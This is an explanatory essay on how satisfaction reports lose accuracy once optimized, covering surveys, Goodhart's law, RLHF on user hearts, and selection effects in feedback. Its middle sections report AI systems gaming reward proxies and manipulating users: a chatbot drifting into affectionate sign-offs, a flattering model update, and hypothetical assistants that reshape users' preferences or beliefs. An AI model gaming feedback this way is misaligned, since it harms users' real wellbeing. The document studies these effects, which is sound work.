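# Goodhart effects when self-reported satisfaction is the target

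## What satisfaction reports measure and how they become targets

Governments, companies and researchers often find out how people are doing by asking them. The answers, from a score for life as a whole to a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply, are reports. They serve as evidence of wellbeing, which is how well a person's life or experience is actually going for them. Reports become a target when an organization pays its staff for better ones, or when engineers train software to elicit them. They can then rise without a matching rise in wellbeing. Such failures are called Goodhart effects, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed something similar in monetary policy in the 1970s.

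### The kinds of report

Governments rely most on life satisfaction. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich states, collected it in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A companion chapter, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), gives the standard wording as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Interviewers are instructed to seek a considered judgement rather than the respondent's current mood. Respondents must decide for themselves which parts of life count and what to compare them with. The polling firm Gallup specifies the comparison by asking respondents to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and to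 name the step they stand on.

Questions about mood rely more on memory than on judgement. In the OECD's version, people rate how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, where 10 means "all of the time". Yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Researchers can get closer to the moment with the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people log what they did during the day, whom they were with and how they felt. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that this method is expensive to run and that economists seldom use it. Mood and life satisfaction can differ even when people answer honestly. The parent of a newborn, for example, may have been miserable yesterday and still rate their life a 9.

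A customer satisfaction report covers one experience, such as a purchase, hotel stay or phone call, and the customer usually gives it soon afterwards. A chatbot user's thumb or heart is narrower because it applies to a single answer. Users often give one without being asked a question, and they may mean that the answer was correct, kind or funny, or may just be saying goodbye. Few users leave this feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages received a heart.

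### Why anyone relies on them

Nobody can observe another person's wellbeing directly. Benjamin and colleagues insist on distinguishing wellbeing from reports of it. They blame ordinary language for much of the confusion between the two, since "happiness" can mean a feeling, the answer to a survey question, or whatever people ultimately aim for. Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists think it depends on how life feels, while others think it depends on getting what one wants. A mood question may suit the first view better and a life satisfaction question the second, but on either view the answer is only a report of wellbeing.

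Still, the answers carry information. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) reasoned that actions can be checked even if feelings can't, and that people who are really dissatisfied should tend to leave. They used household panels from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia, which interview the same people every year, to study four events: moving house, separating from a partner, changing jobs and going into hospital. They tried to predict who would experience each event the following year, using one model based on a single satisfaction number (with housing, partner, job or health) and another based on a set of social and economic facts, including income, employment, marital status, children, education and region. Both models also allowed for age and for stable differences between individuals.

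The single satisfaction number explained more of the variation than the social and economic facts did in 9 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by thin margins. It explained 9.1% against 8.9% for house moves in Germany, and 4.4% against 2.0% for job changes in the United Kingdom. For house moves in Australia, the facts explained more, 22.0% against 19.5%. Kaiser and Oswald concede that nine out of twelve would not satisfy a purist. The more telling result may be that in years when people report less satisfaction than is usual for them, they are more likely to leave soon after, and the relation is close to a straight line. Kaiser and Oswald say they do not know how people manage to put a number on a feeling so consistently.

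This is good evidence that reports are worth collecting, but it comes from answers to research interviewers, whose pay does not depend on how satisfied the respondent is. That independence is lost when someone has a stake in the results. More than half of the OECD's members have built such measures into national wellbeing initiatives, and some governments use them in budget decisions. Companies adopted such measures earlier and have taken their use further.

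### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash explained some of this, but Goodhart recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

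Goodhart described this effect in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper on Britain's troubled system of monetary management that he first presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control things. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong for most of the evidence, and it is safer to say that a measure which tracks something well tends to track it less well once it becomes a target.

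The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, or somewhat earlier, from the evaluation of social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more its use will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a scheme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much schoolchildren's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the lessons got worse. Campbell also predicted that if governments judged local services by residents' opinions in surveys, there would be campaigns to get residents to answer in a particular way, and something like ballot-box stuffing. He thought satisfaction surveys could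 stay useful, given safeguards that nobody had yet developed.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms that "Goodhart's law" now covers. In its setup, a "regulator", who could be any manager or official, cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M. For satisfaction reports, G is wellbeing and M is self-reported satisfaction.

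**Regressional.** Every measure contains some error, and anyone who picks the highest scores picks high errors along with high quality: the hotel at the top of a chain's guest survey is probably a good hotel that also had a lucky month. In the simplest model M = G + noise. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, a hotel that scores m points above average is on average better by only

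m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

With equal variances, that is half of its apparent lead. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, since in this model the top scorer still has the highest expected true value.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. For example, patients may be more satisfied where care is better, but the clinics with near-perfect scores may be those whose doctors prescribe whatever patients ask for.

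In a **causal** Goodhart effect, the regulator changes something that affects the measure but not the goal. For example, a shop starts handing out chocolates just before the questionnaire, and scores go up although the service hasn't changed.

In an **adversarial** Goodhart effect, someone else manipulates the measure for their own ends. For example, a car salesman whose commission depends on the survey asks each buyer to give him a ten as a favour.

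The first two require only that somebody choose among existing things by their scores. The third requires somebody to intervene, and the fourth requires a second party. All four often occur together.

### Three ways a rating becomes a target

The oldest way to make satisfaction reports a target is to tie bonuses to them. A hotel chain emails its guests a questionnaire, averages the answers for each hotel, and pays a bonus to managers whose average passes a set mark. The managers now gain from anything that raises the average, whether that is cleaner rooms or telling guests at checkout how much a perfect score would mean to the staff. Manheim and Garrabrant class this with the "cobra effect", named for a story, perhaps untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Goodhart observed that authorities who have announced a target often want to show that they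 met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. The chain's head office may therefore not look very hard for manipulation by its managers.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B of a product, collects ratings from both groups, and keeps the version with the higher average. It then tests the winner against a new variant and repeats the process, sometimes for years. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a reliable difference in ratings must come from the difference between the versions. But users of the winning version are not necessarily better off, because the test does not show how that version raised the ratings. A clearer help page could raise them, but so could a cheerful animation right before the rating screen.

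Chance also makes the highest satisfaction score likely to be an overestimate. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an auction. An item is worth ten dollars to every bidder, and each bidder's estimate is off by a couple of dollars in either direction. The winner probably guessed too high, even though no bidder was biased. A company that tries twenty equally good versions and keeps the top scorer will probably overestimate it for the same reason, and the likely overestimate grows with the number of versions tried. A second test with new users will reveal most of this error, but it won't reveal whether a version consistently gets higher ratings for a reason unrelated to its users' good.

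The third way is to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on people's ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, who describe the method this way in *Position* (2026), would like developers to optimize models for long-term wellbeing instead.

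1. Paid raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, many thousands of times over.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It can then give a score to any answer, including answers no human has seen.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This step repeats many times.

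People provide ratings in the first step. After that, the target is a prediction of what a rater would like, which is an even less direct measure of anyone's wellbeing than the ratings themselves.

Developers can use feedback from a product's users in place of paid raters' judgments or alongside them. Han and colleagues did this with the chatbot Meta AI, choosing heart reactions as their signal. Hearts were plentiful enough in absolute numbers, easy to read as positive, and correlated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts a user gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Returning to a product is a commercial measure, and a person may return for good or bad reasons. Han and colleagues call the heart a proxy and do not claim to optimize users' true satisfaction.

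They then collected a million example conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live A/B tests. Finally, they trained a language model against three reward models together, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over a version trained without the hearts model, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The most visible change in the answers was a more positive, bubbly tone.

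Heavy training on hearts also had the unintended effect of making the model repeatedly end its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" A likely explanation is that users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly. The reward model would then have learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the language model would have learned to produce farewells because they scored well.

This could happen without anyone at Meta or the model intending it. At each training step, the model wrote four candidate answers, and the procedure favoured the one with the highest score. If answers with an affectionate goodbye score slightly higher, they are favoured slightly more often and become more common over the roughly ten thousand steps. Arbital makes the general point that even a neutral search for high values of a measure tends to find cases where the measure overstates the goal, because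 some of the highest values occur there. A company that keeps the winners of its A/B tests is running a slower search of the same kind. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and such a search can also produce flattery that neither the engineers nor the model intended.

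## Changing the report and changing the wellbeing

Meta's chatbot may have received more hearts because it gave better answers, or because users were responding to its fond goodbyes. The number of hearts is the same either way, so telling which explanation is right requires knowing how the chatbot's actions led users to give them.

### The channels

Imagine a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow leads from a system's action to people's wellbeing, and another from their wellbeing to their reports. A clinic that cures a patient's back pain raises her score along this path. But the clinic's actions can also reach the average score through four other channels:

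- Who answers. The clinic sends the questionnaire only to patients who completed their treatment. Nobody's answer changes, but the average rises.
- Mood at the time of asking. The receptionist hands over the questionnaire with a coffee and a joke.
- The standard of comparison. A leaflet explains that most people with bad backs never recover, and a modest improvement starts to look like a triumph.
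- Beliefs about what happened or about the asker. A patient thinks an operation succeeded when it didn't, or suspects that her surgeon will read her answer.

The gap is what these four channels contribute. To put it more exactly, let R(w, c) be the average report when wellbeing is w and the four other channels are in state c. Let 0 stand for how things would have been without the system's action, and 1 for how they are with it. The change in the report then has two parts:

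[R(w₁, c₁) − R(w₀, c₁)] + [R(w₀, c₁) − R(w₀, c₀)]

The first bracket is the part due to wellbeing and the second is the gap. Suppose the clinic's average goes from 6.0 to 7.5, and that patients would have reported 6.9 if their lives had stayed the same while everything else changed. The gap is then 0.9, and only 0.6 of the rise reflects better lives. Nobody can observe the 6.9, so estimating a gap takes an experiment or an independent measure. The gap can also be negative. For example, a doctor who tells patients an unwelcome truth may improve their lives but lower her scores.

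Mood, standards and beliefs can make a life better or worse. A good mood, for example, is pleasant. The diagram therefore needs arrows from all three to wellbeing as well as to the report. If one of them changes the report by changing wellbeing, that effect counts as a change in wellbeing. The gap between the report and wellbeing includes only the effects that bypass wellbeing.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw a similar distinction between "improvement" and "gaming". They imagine a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more in order to get the job are improving if contributing makes them better programmers, and gaming the test if skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill. Miller and colleagues note that "gaming" usually carries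 a moral judgement, made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. A gap between reported satisfaction and wellbeing implies no such judgement, since a dentist who moves to a sunnier building may open one without meaning to.

A service often affects its score through the customer's mood. A good dinner, for example, puts diners in a good mood, which leads them to give a higher rating. A restaurant can also improve their mood directly by bringing free liqueur with the bill, which makes its ratings a poorer guide to the cooking. This is one form of the causal Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

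### Why optimizing reports should open a gap

The argument that a gap will appear when reports become a target has four premises:

1. Reports respond to things other than wellbeing.
2. The system can affect those things.
3. Doing so is sometimes cheaper than improving lives.
4. Optimization finds what is cheap.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise, that satisfaction scores reflect influences other than wellbeing, but one can doubt that these influences matter. Kaiser and Oswald found that the scores predict what people go on to do, but this shows only that the other influences were modest when nobody was deliberately using them to change the scores. Surveying many people cancels out random influences, but not those that push every answer the same way, such as a joke from the receptionist.

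The second premise is false of some systems. A water company has little influence over its customers' mood when they answer a national survey run by someone else, and it can't choose who takes part. Most safeguards target this premise, including training methods that block a channel. The premise is hard to deny for a product that collects its own ratings, such as a chatbot that talks to the user right up to the moment of the thumbs-up. *REALab* (2020), a paper on a simulated environment for studying such problems, uses the example of an automated personal assistant and argues that the assistant can influence any form of feedback. It lists the question "how satisfied are you with the current situation?" as one such form.

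In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal test for this kind of opportunity. They use causal influence diagrams, which have one node for the system's decision, one for the quantity it is rewarded for, and others for relevant facts about the world. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if controlling that variable is a way to get more reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks it is rewarded for. The opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender may gain by changing them, perhaps because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

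If the reward is a satisfaction report, then wellbeing, mood, standards and beliefs all lie on such paths. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to improve wellbeing alongside incentives to change the other three, but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show which is stronger. That depends on how much effort each change takes, and so on the third premise.

The best reason to doubt the third premise is that honest improvement may be the easiest way to get a good score, since fooling people takes effort and they catch on. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the score depends only on a symptom of quality, as a report is a symptom of wellbeing, and people still raise the quality itself because changing both together is easier than changing the symptom alone. Nursing may be like this, since being kind to patients is easier than acting kind while neglecting them. But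 the premise only has to hold sometimes, and it depends on how hard it is to raise the score further. A hospital that already treats its patients well may need a new ward to treat them noticeably better, and a new ward costs more than a friendlier discharge letter.

As for the fourth premise, real organizations don't search very hard. They try a few things, stop when the numbers look respectable, and employ people with scruples. A weaker search should produce a smaller gap, perhaps one too small to matter. But even a search that is neither clever nor deliberate can produce some gap, as the farewells from Meta's chatbot showed.

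The conclusion is fairly modest. It is that reports will rise by more than wellbeing does, and wellbeing may still rise.

### Ten units of effort

A small model gives a sense of the possible cost. A system has ten units of effort to divide between improving people's lives and raising their reports by other means. If e units go to real improvement, 10 − e are left for report-raising. Returns diminish in both:

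rise in wellbeing = a√e

rise in report = a√e + b√(10 − e)

The term a√e appears in both lines because a better life also raises the report. The constants a and b set how much each kind of effort yields.

The report is highest when the next bit of effort would add the same amount in either use. When a = b = 1, this means splitting the ten units evenly. The report then rises by √5 + √5 = 4.47, while wellbeing rises by √5 = 2.24. If all ten units had gone into real improvement, wellbeing would have risen by √10 = 3.16. Maximizing the report therefore raises wellbeing by 0.93 less than was possible, a loss of 29%. Half of the rise in the report is a gap between the report and wellbeing.

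People are nonetheless better off than if the system had done nothing. The philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss in *Against Proxy Optimization*. "Ideal proxy loss" is the best attainable outcome minus the outcome of maximizing the measure, here 0.93. "Actual proxy loss" is the starting point minus that same outcome, here −2.24, which is a gain. A hotel chain could truthfully cite this gain to defend its satisfaction bonus, even if a critic truthfully cited the ideal proxy loss.

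These numbers depend on the square roots, which make the first bit of effort in each activity the most productive. A system that maximizes the report will therefore put some effort into both activities, however weak one of them is. The share that goes to real improvement is a²/(a² + b²), which shrinks as the system gets better at raising reports without improving wellbeing. If returns were constant instead, all the effort would go to the activity with the higher return, so no effort would go to improving wellbeing if raising reports had even a slight advantage.

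So far report-raising has only wasted effort. Now suppose that it also harms people, lowering wellbeing by h√(10 − e). A doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for, for example, may please them but leave some with side effects. If people notice the harm before they answer, it is subtracted from the report too; otherwise the formula for the report stays the same. The table shows the results in each case when the system maximizes the report.

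| Harm (h) | Report, harm unnoticed | Wellbeing, harm unnoticed | Report, harm noticed | Wellbeing, harm noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | 1.12 | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 4.47 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.47 | −2.24 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

When people notice the harm, the system no longer gains from report-raising at h = 1, so it stops, and wellbeing reaches its maximum. When they don't notice, the report stays at 4.47 down the column while wellbeing goes from a gain of 2.24 to a loss of 2.24. The dangerous harms are therefore the ones that occur after people answer the questionnaire, or that they never connect with the service.

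Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a more general version of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their example, a recommender uses limited resources to produce four goods: advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. Its objective counts only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, as the recommender takes resources from variety and community wellbeing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. When the objective is reported satisfaction, it leaves out whatever people can't perceive by the time they answer, such as slow damage to their health or savings.

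Neth points out that the lowest possible level of a missing good may not be so bad. Maximizing the measure leaves people worse off than they are now only if at least one of the missing goods matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for driving it to its minimum, a condition he calls Actual Balance. Health seems to meet this condition, but variety in a video feed may not. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

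### Hard cases

The discussion so far has assumed that we can distinguish a change in wellbeing from a change in how people report it. Whether we can often depends on what wellbeing is. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that philosophers usually group theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* says that hedonists define wellbeing as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and that Jeremy Bentham measured each experience by its intensity and duration. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

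Many social scientists hold a different view, that a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied with it. In a working paper on such theories, the Happier Lives Institute remarks that philosophers barely discuss them, and argues that they are a kind of desire theory in which what counts is a person's desire about their life as a whole. These theories bring wellbeing closest to the report, but the two can still differ. A person can be satisfied and say otherwise, or politely answer 9 while privately thinking 6.

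Leaving unhappy patients off a survey's mailing list makes nobody's life better under any theory of wellbeing, so any increase it causes in average reported satisfaction is not an increase in wellbeing. The theories disagree about whether changing respondents' mood, standards or beliefs changes their wellbeing.

*Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a crossover trial that tested four conditions on 46 people with asthma: an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. The amount of air they could force out of their lungs improved by 20.1% with albuterol and by about 7.5% under each of the other conditions. But they reported 50% relief with albuterol, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with sham acupuncture and 21% with no treatment. Compared with no treatment, the placebo inhaler raised reported relief by 24 percentage points without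 measurably improving lung function.

Belief accounts for at least part of those 24 points. If the patients felt less breathless, a hedonist will count the relief as a real gain in wellbeing. If they felt the same and said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, their reports improved but their wellbeing did not, on any theory. Someone who counts health as a good in itself will say that the placebo did not improve it, and may add that a patient who feels fine is less likely to use the inhaler that works. The trial can't show whether the patients felt better, because the only evidence of how they felt is what they reported.

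**Consolation after a loss.** A widower talks to a friend for an hour, feels less alone, and rates his week a 5 when he would have given it a 3. For a hedonist, the value of this comfort depends mainly on how long it lasts. Comfort that carries him through the month is a real improvement, while comfort that fades ten minutes after the survey adds very little, although the score is the same. On an objective-list theory, the friendship adds to his wellbeing, but the loss of his wife still counts against it. If the friend consoled him with a falsehood, such as that his wife had felt no pain, a hedonist may still approve. Anyone who thinks it is bad for people to be deceived about what matters to them will say that at least part of the rise in his score does not reflect a rise in his wellbeing.

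A woman who has always measured herself against her more successful sister learns in therapy to stop. Her income, job and marriage haven't changed, but her life satisfaction rises from 4 to 7. Like the clinic's leaflet, therapy changed her standard of comparison, but her new standard lasts. She also sleeps better and enjoys her birthday, so a hedonist would say her wellbeing has improved. A life satisfaction theorist would agree, provided she endorses the new standard on reflection and isn't just repeating it to please her therapist. An objective list theorist would want to know what else changed, and in particular whether she now gets on with her sister or has merely stopped hoping for things that would have been good for her.

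In a gratitude exercise, people list things they are grateful for and then complete a survey about their lives. Results are mixed and depend heavily on what the comparison group does. The trial in *Positive Psychology and Gratitude Interventions* compared gratitude lists with lists of neutral events and lists of hassles. The gratitude group gained more in positive feeling, but people who listed neutral events changed about as much on life satisfaction, happiness and depression, possibly because many of them had written down pleasant events anyway. *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention’s Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students* summarizes an early review of 12 studies, which found that gratitude exercises were better than writing about daily hassles but no better than other comparison tasks. Most of the 64 studies in *The effects of gratitude interventions*, a systematic review,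 were at high risk of bias.

If the exercise does work, someone who keeps a gratitude diary for a year may come to notice and enjoy more of her life, which makes her better off on most theories of wellbeing. When a company puts "name three things you love about our app" right above the rating scale, it uses the same exercise to change what users think about for half a minute. On almost any theory, little of any resulting change in ratings would come from a change in wellbeing.

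In all four cases, the score alone does not show whether the person's wellbeing changed or only their report of it. It helps to know whether the change lasted, whether it rested on something true, and whether the person would endorse it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes a similar position on people whose moral preferences shift between sessions. It argues that some shifts are legitimate and an AI system should follow them, that others are not, and that telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism that produced them.

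### Influenceable preferences

A system may change people's sincere judgments, which they then report honestly. This is harder to manage than lying or politeness. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly but feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

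Standard models of a learning system use a single fixed reward function to score every action. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it covers three of the four channels through which a gap can open. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues count this as influence if the person's states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition of the gap above uses the same baseline, which is hard to apply to someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for years.

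Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. In his ordinary state, Bob values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them gets 30 from leaving him alone for three steps and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from exposing him for three steps. It therefore converts him, and the advantage of doing so grows with the number of steps it plans for. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If a person's average evaluation can be higher in the second state than anything attainable in the first, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person.

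Planning less far ahead helps with Bob, but it can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later makes readers trust the website less, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, unlike one that plans further ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for which evaluation should count and find fault with all of them. Using the person's final evaluation gives the system even more reason to convert Bob. Using the initial evaluation can lock people into their original views. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what its patient wanted at the outset may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorsed then, even if he would later have questioned them. The most cautious rule allows an action only if the person would prefer it to inaction from every state they could be in. Under this rule, the system correctly does nothing in Bob's case,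 but the rule also excludes a good deal of therapy and teaching, which aim to change the person.

A second example shows a deeper difficulty. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is glad and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Most people would leave Bob alone, but many would nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers. Any reason to treat the cases differently, perhaps that exercise is good for Diana and that conspiracy theories are false, has to come from outside the record of what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences in general. A system that satisfies people's preferences may be respecting what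 they want or shaping it, and we can't tell which from their expressed satisfaction.

### Is there anything for the report to be a proxy for?

Talk of a gap between reported satisfaction and wellbeing treats the report as a proxy for something that matters more. There are philosophical doubts about that something. Carroll and colleagues question whether a person has one "true reward function" behind the changing ones. *Constructive Alignment* contends that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so the target is neither fixed nor independent of the system aiming at it. If there is no fact about how well Alice's life is going apart from what she thinks of it as she changes, there seems to be nothing for the gap to measure her reports against.

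Neth, who criticizes the maximizing of proxies, partly answers this by showing that the criticism requires rather few beliefs about "true" value. His condition of Actual Balance needs only a ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete. It doesn't need a unique scale of value or a way of saying how much better one outcome is than another. The 0.9 in the clinic example does assume a common scale for wellbeing and reports, so one should treat such figures as illustrations. But to say that patients' scores went up while their lives got no better, one need only judge that the second state isn't better than the first. People constantly make such judgments, including about themselves, as when someone looks back on a year of feeling fine and concludes that it was a bad one.

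The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose work Neth builds on, worries about influence in the opposite direction. In what he calls value capture, a simplified metric replaces the richer value it was supposed to track. A man who rates his day every evening may begin to plan his days for the rating, and turn down a difficult visit to his father because it would lower his score by two points. His reports are sincere, but his standard has changed to fit the scale. As with therapy, whether there is a gap between his reports and his wellbeing depends on whether one thinks his life has got better, and in some cases no one can say. That doubt applies only to changes of this kind, and not to the clinic that left its unhappy patients off the mailing list.

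## Choosing whom to ask and when

When a clinic leaves its unhappy patients off the survey mailing list, its average score rises because the low answers are missing. This is a selection effect, a change in the average score caused by who receives the survey and who replies.

### How the average moves

Let Y be the rating a person would give and p the chance that the person ends up giving it, which combines the chance of getting a request with the chance of answering it. In a large group, the average among respondents is the average of Y × p divided by the average of p. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance,

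mean among respondents − mean of the whole group = Cov(Y, p) / average p

The covariance is positive when people with higher ratings are more likely to respond, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when the two are unrelated.

If an app has 100 users, 60 of whom would answer 5 and 40 of whom would answer 2, the true mean is 3.8. If the happy users respond with probability 0.5 and the unhappy ones with probability 0.1, the company can expect 30 fives and 4 twos, which average 4.65, or 0.85 too high. The formula gives the same error, since the covariance is 0.288, the average chance of responding is 0.34, and 0.288 / 0.34 = 0.85.

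Collecting more answers does not remove the error if happy users remain five times as likely to respond as unhappy ones. Doubling the response probabilities, to 1.0 for happy users and 0.2 for unhappy users, produces 68 ratings with the same average of 4.65. The company also cannot detect the error from the ratings alone, because a different group of users could produce the same ratings. If 88 happy and 12 unhappy users each had about a one-in-three chance of responding, the company would still expect about 30 fives and 4 twos, but the true mean would be 4.64.

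### Who answers when nobody is steering

Unhappy people often respond more when nobody prompts them, so feedback can understate satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a commercial language model for which 34% of the feedback was positive, although the estimate after correcting for selection was 83%. If every rating was sincere, a gap that large means dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

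Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco then tested corrections on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who responded unevenly. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction was off by 4 to 13 points when it started from rough knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Similar corrections without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the ratings equally well.

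The problem is worse when few people give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on only about 200 of the assistant's replies, or 0.6%. When so few people click, a minor change to the button's design could mean that mostly different people click.

Dissatisfied users are sometimes gone before anyone can ask them for feedback. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes an assistant that couldn't ask for feedback when people interrupted it and told it to stop. Dissatisfied users often did this, so the feedback it collected leaned towards satisfaction. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) found that people were less likely to come back in the days after an unhelpful exchange, so a survey of active users under-represents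 people who had one. If 90% of the happy users in the example return next month and 60% of the unhappy ones do, the average is 4.08 even if everyone who returns answers.

### What a prompt does

The largest study of what happens when a platform starts asking users for reviews covers Steam, a store for PC games. On 30 October 2019 Steam's owner, Valve, began prompting players to review games they had recently played, saying it wanted to include more voices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. Valve does not publish what triggers the prompt, but the data show a threshold at three hours of play. Before the change, players wrote 3,255 reviews at 179 minutes of play and 3,390 at 180 minutes. Afterwards, they wrote 2,316 at 179 minutes and 11,163 at 180.

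Players with just under and just over three hours of play should have much the same experience of a game, so a sudden difference between their reviews probably comes from the prompt. After the change, the share of positive reviews jumped by 7.4 percentage points at the three-hour threshold, compared with 0.8 points before. Chen and colleagues estimate that 96.4% of the added reviews were positive, against 85.9% of reviews by players just below the threshold. Across the games they could follow before and after the change, positive reviews per day nearly tripled, while negative ones rose by a quarter.

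The new scores were not necessarily less accurate, since most players may have been content all along but not written reviews. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an emailed request made ratings less extreme. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) examined 238,809 reviews at four online retailers and found far fewer one- and two-star ratings among reviews prompted by email than among those that customers volunteered. Steam's scores seem to have stayed about as useful for choosing between games. With 50 reviews per game, their rank correlation with critics' scores went from 0.42 to 0.41.

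However, a rise this large makes a score from 2020 incomparable with one from 2018, and it can hide a decline. Chen and colleagues identified months when reviews by players with under two hours of play became sharply worse. For reviews written just above the prompt's three-hour threshold, a label with fixed percentage boundaries, like Steam's "Mostly Negative", changed in response to 42% of these downturns before the prompt was introduced and 12% afterwards. The figures for reviews just below the threshold were 41% and 47%. The reviews still contained most of the information, but scores were so close to the maximum that they rarely crossed a boundary. The prompt also reaches only players who stayed for three hours, so it misses those who gave up in disgust after one.

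### Asking the right people

Valve applied one rule to everybody. A company that wants a high score can be choosier, and four tactics are common.

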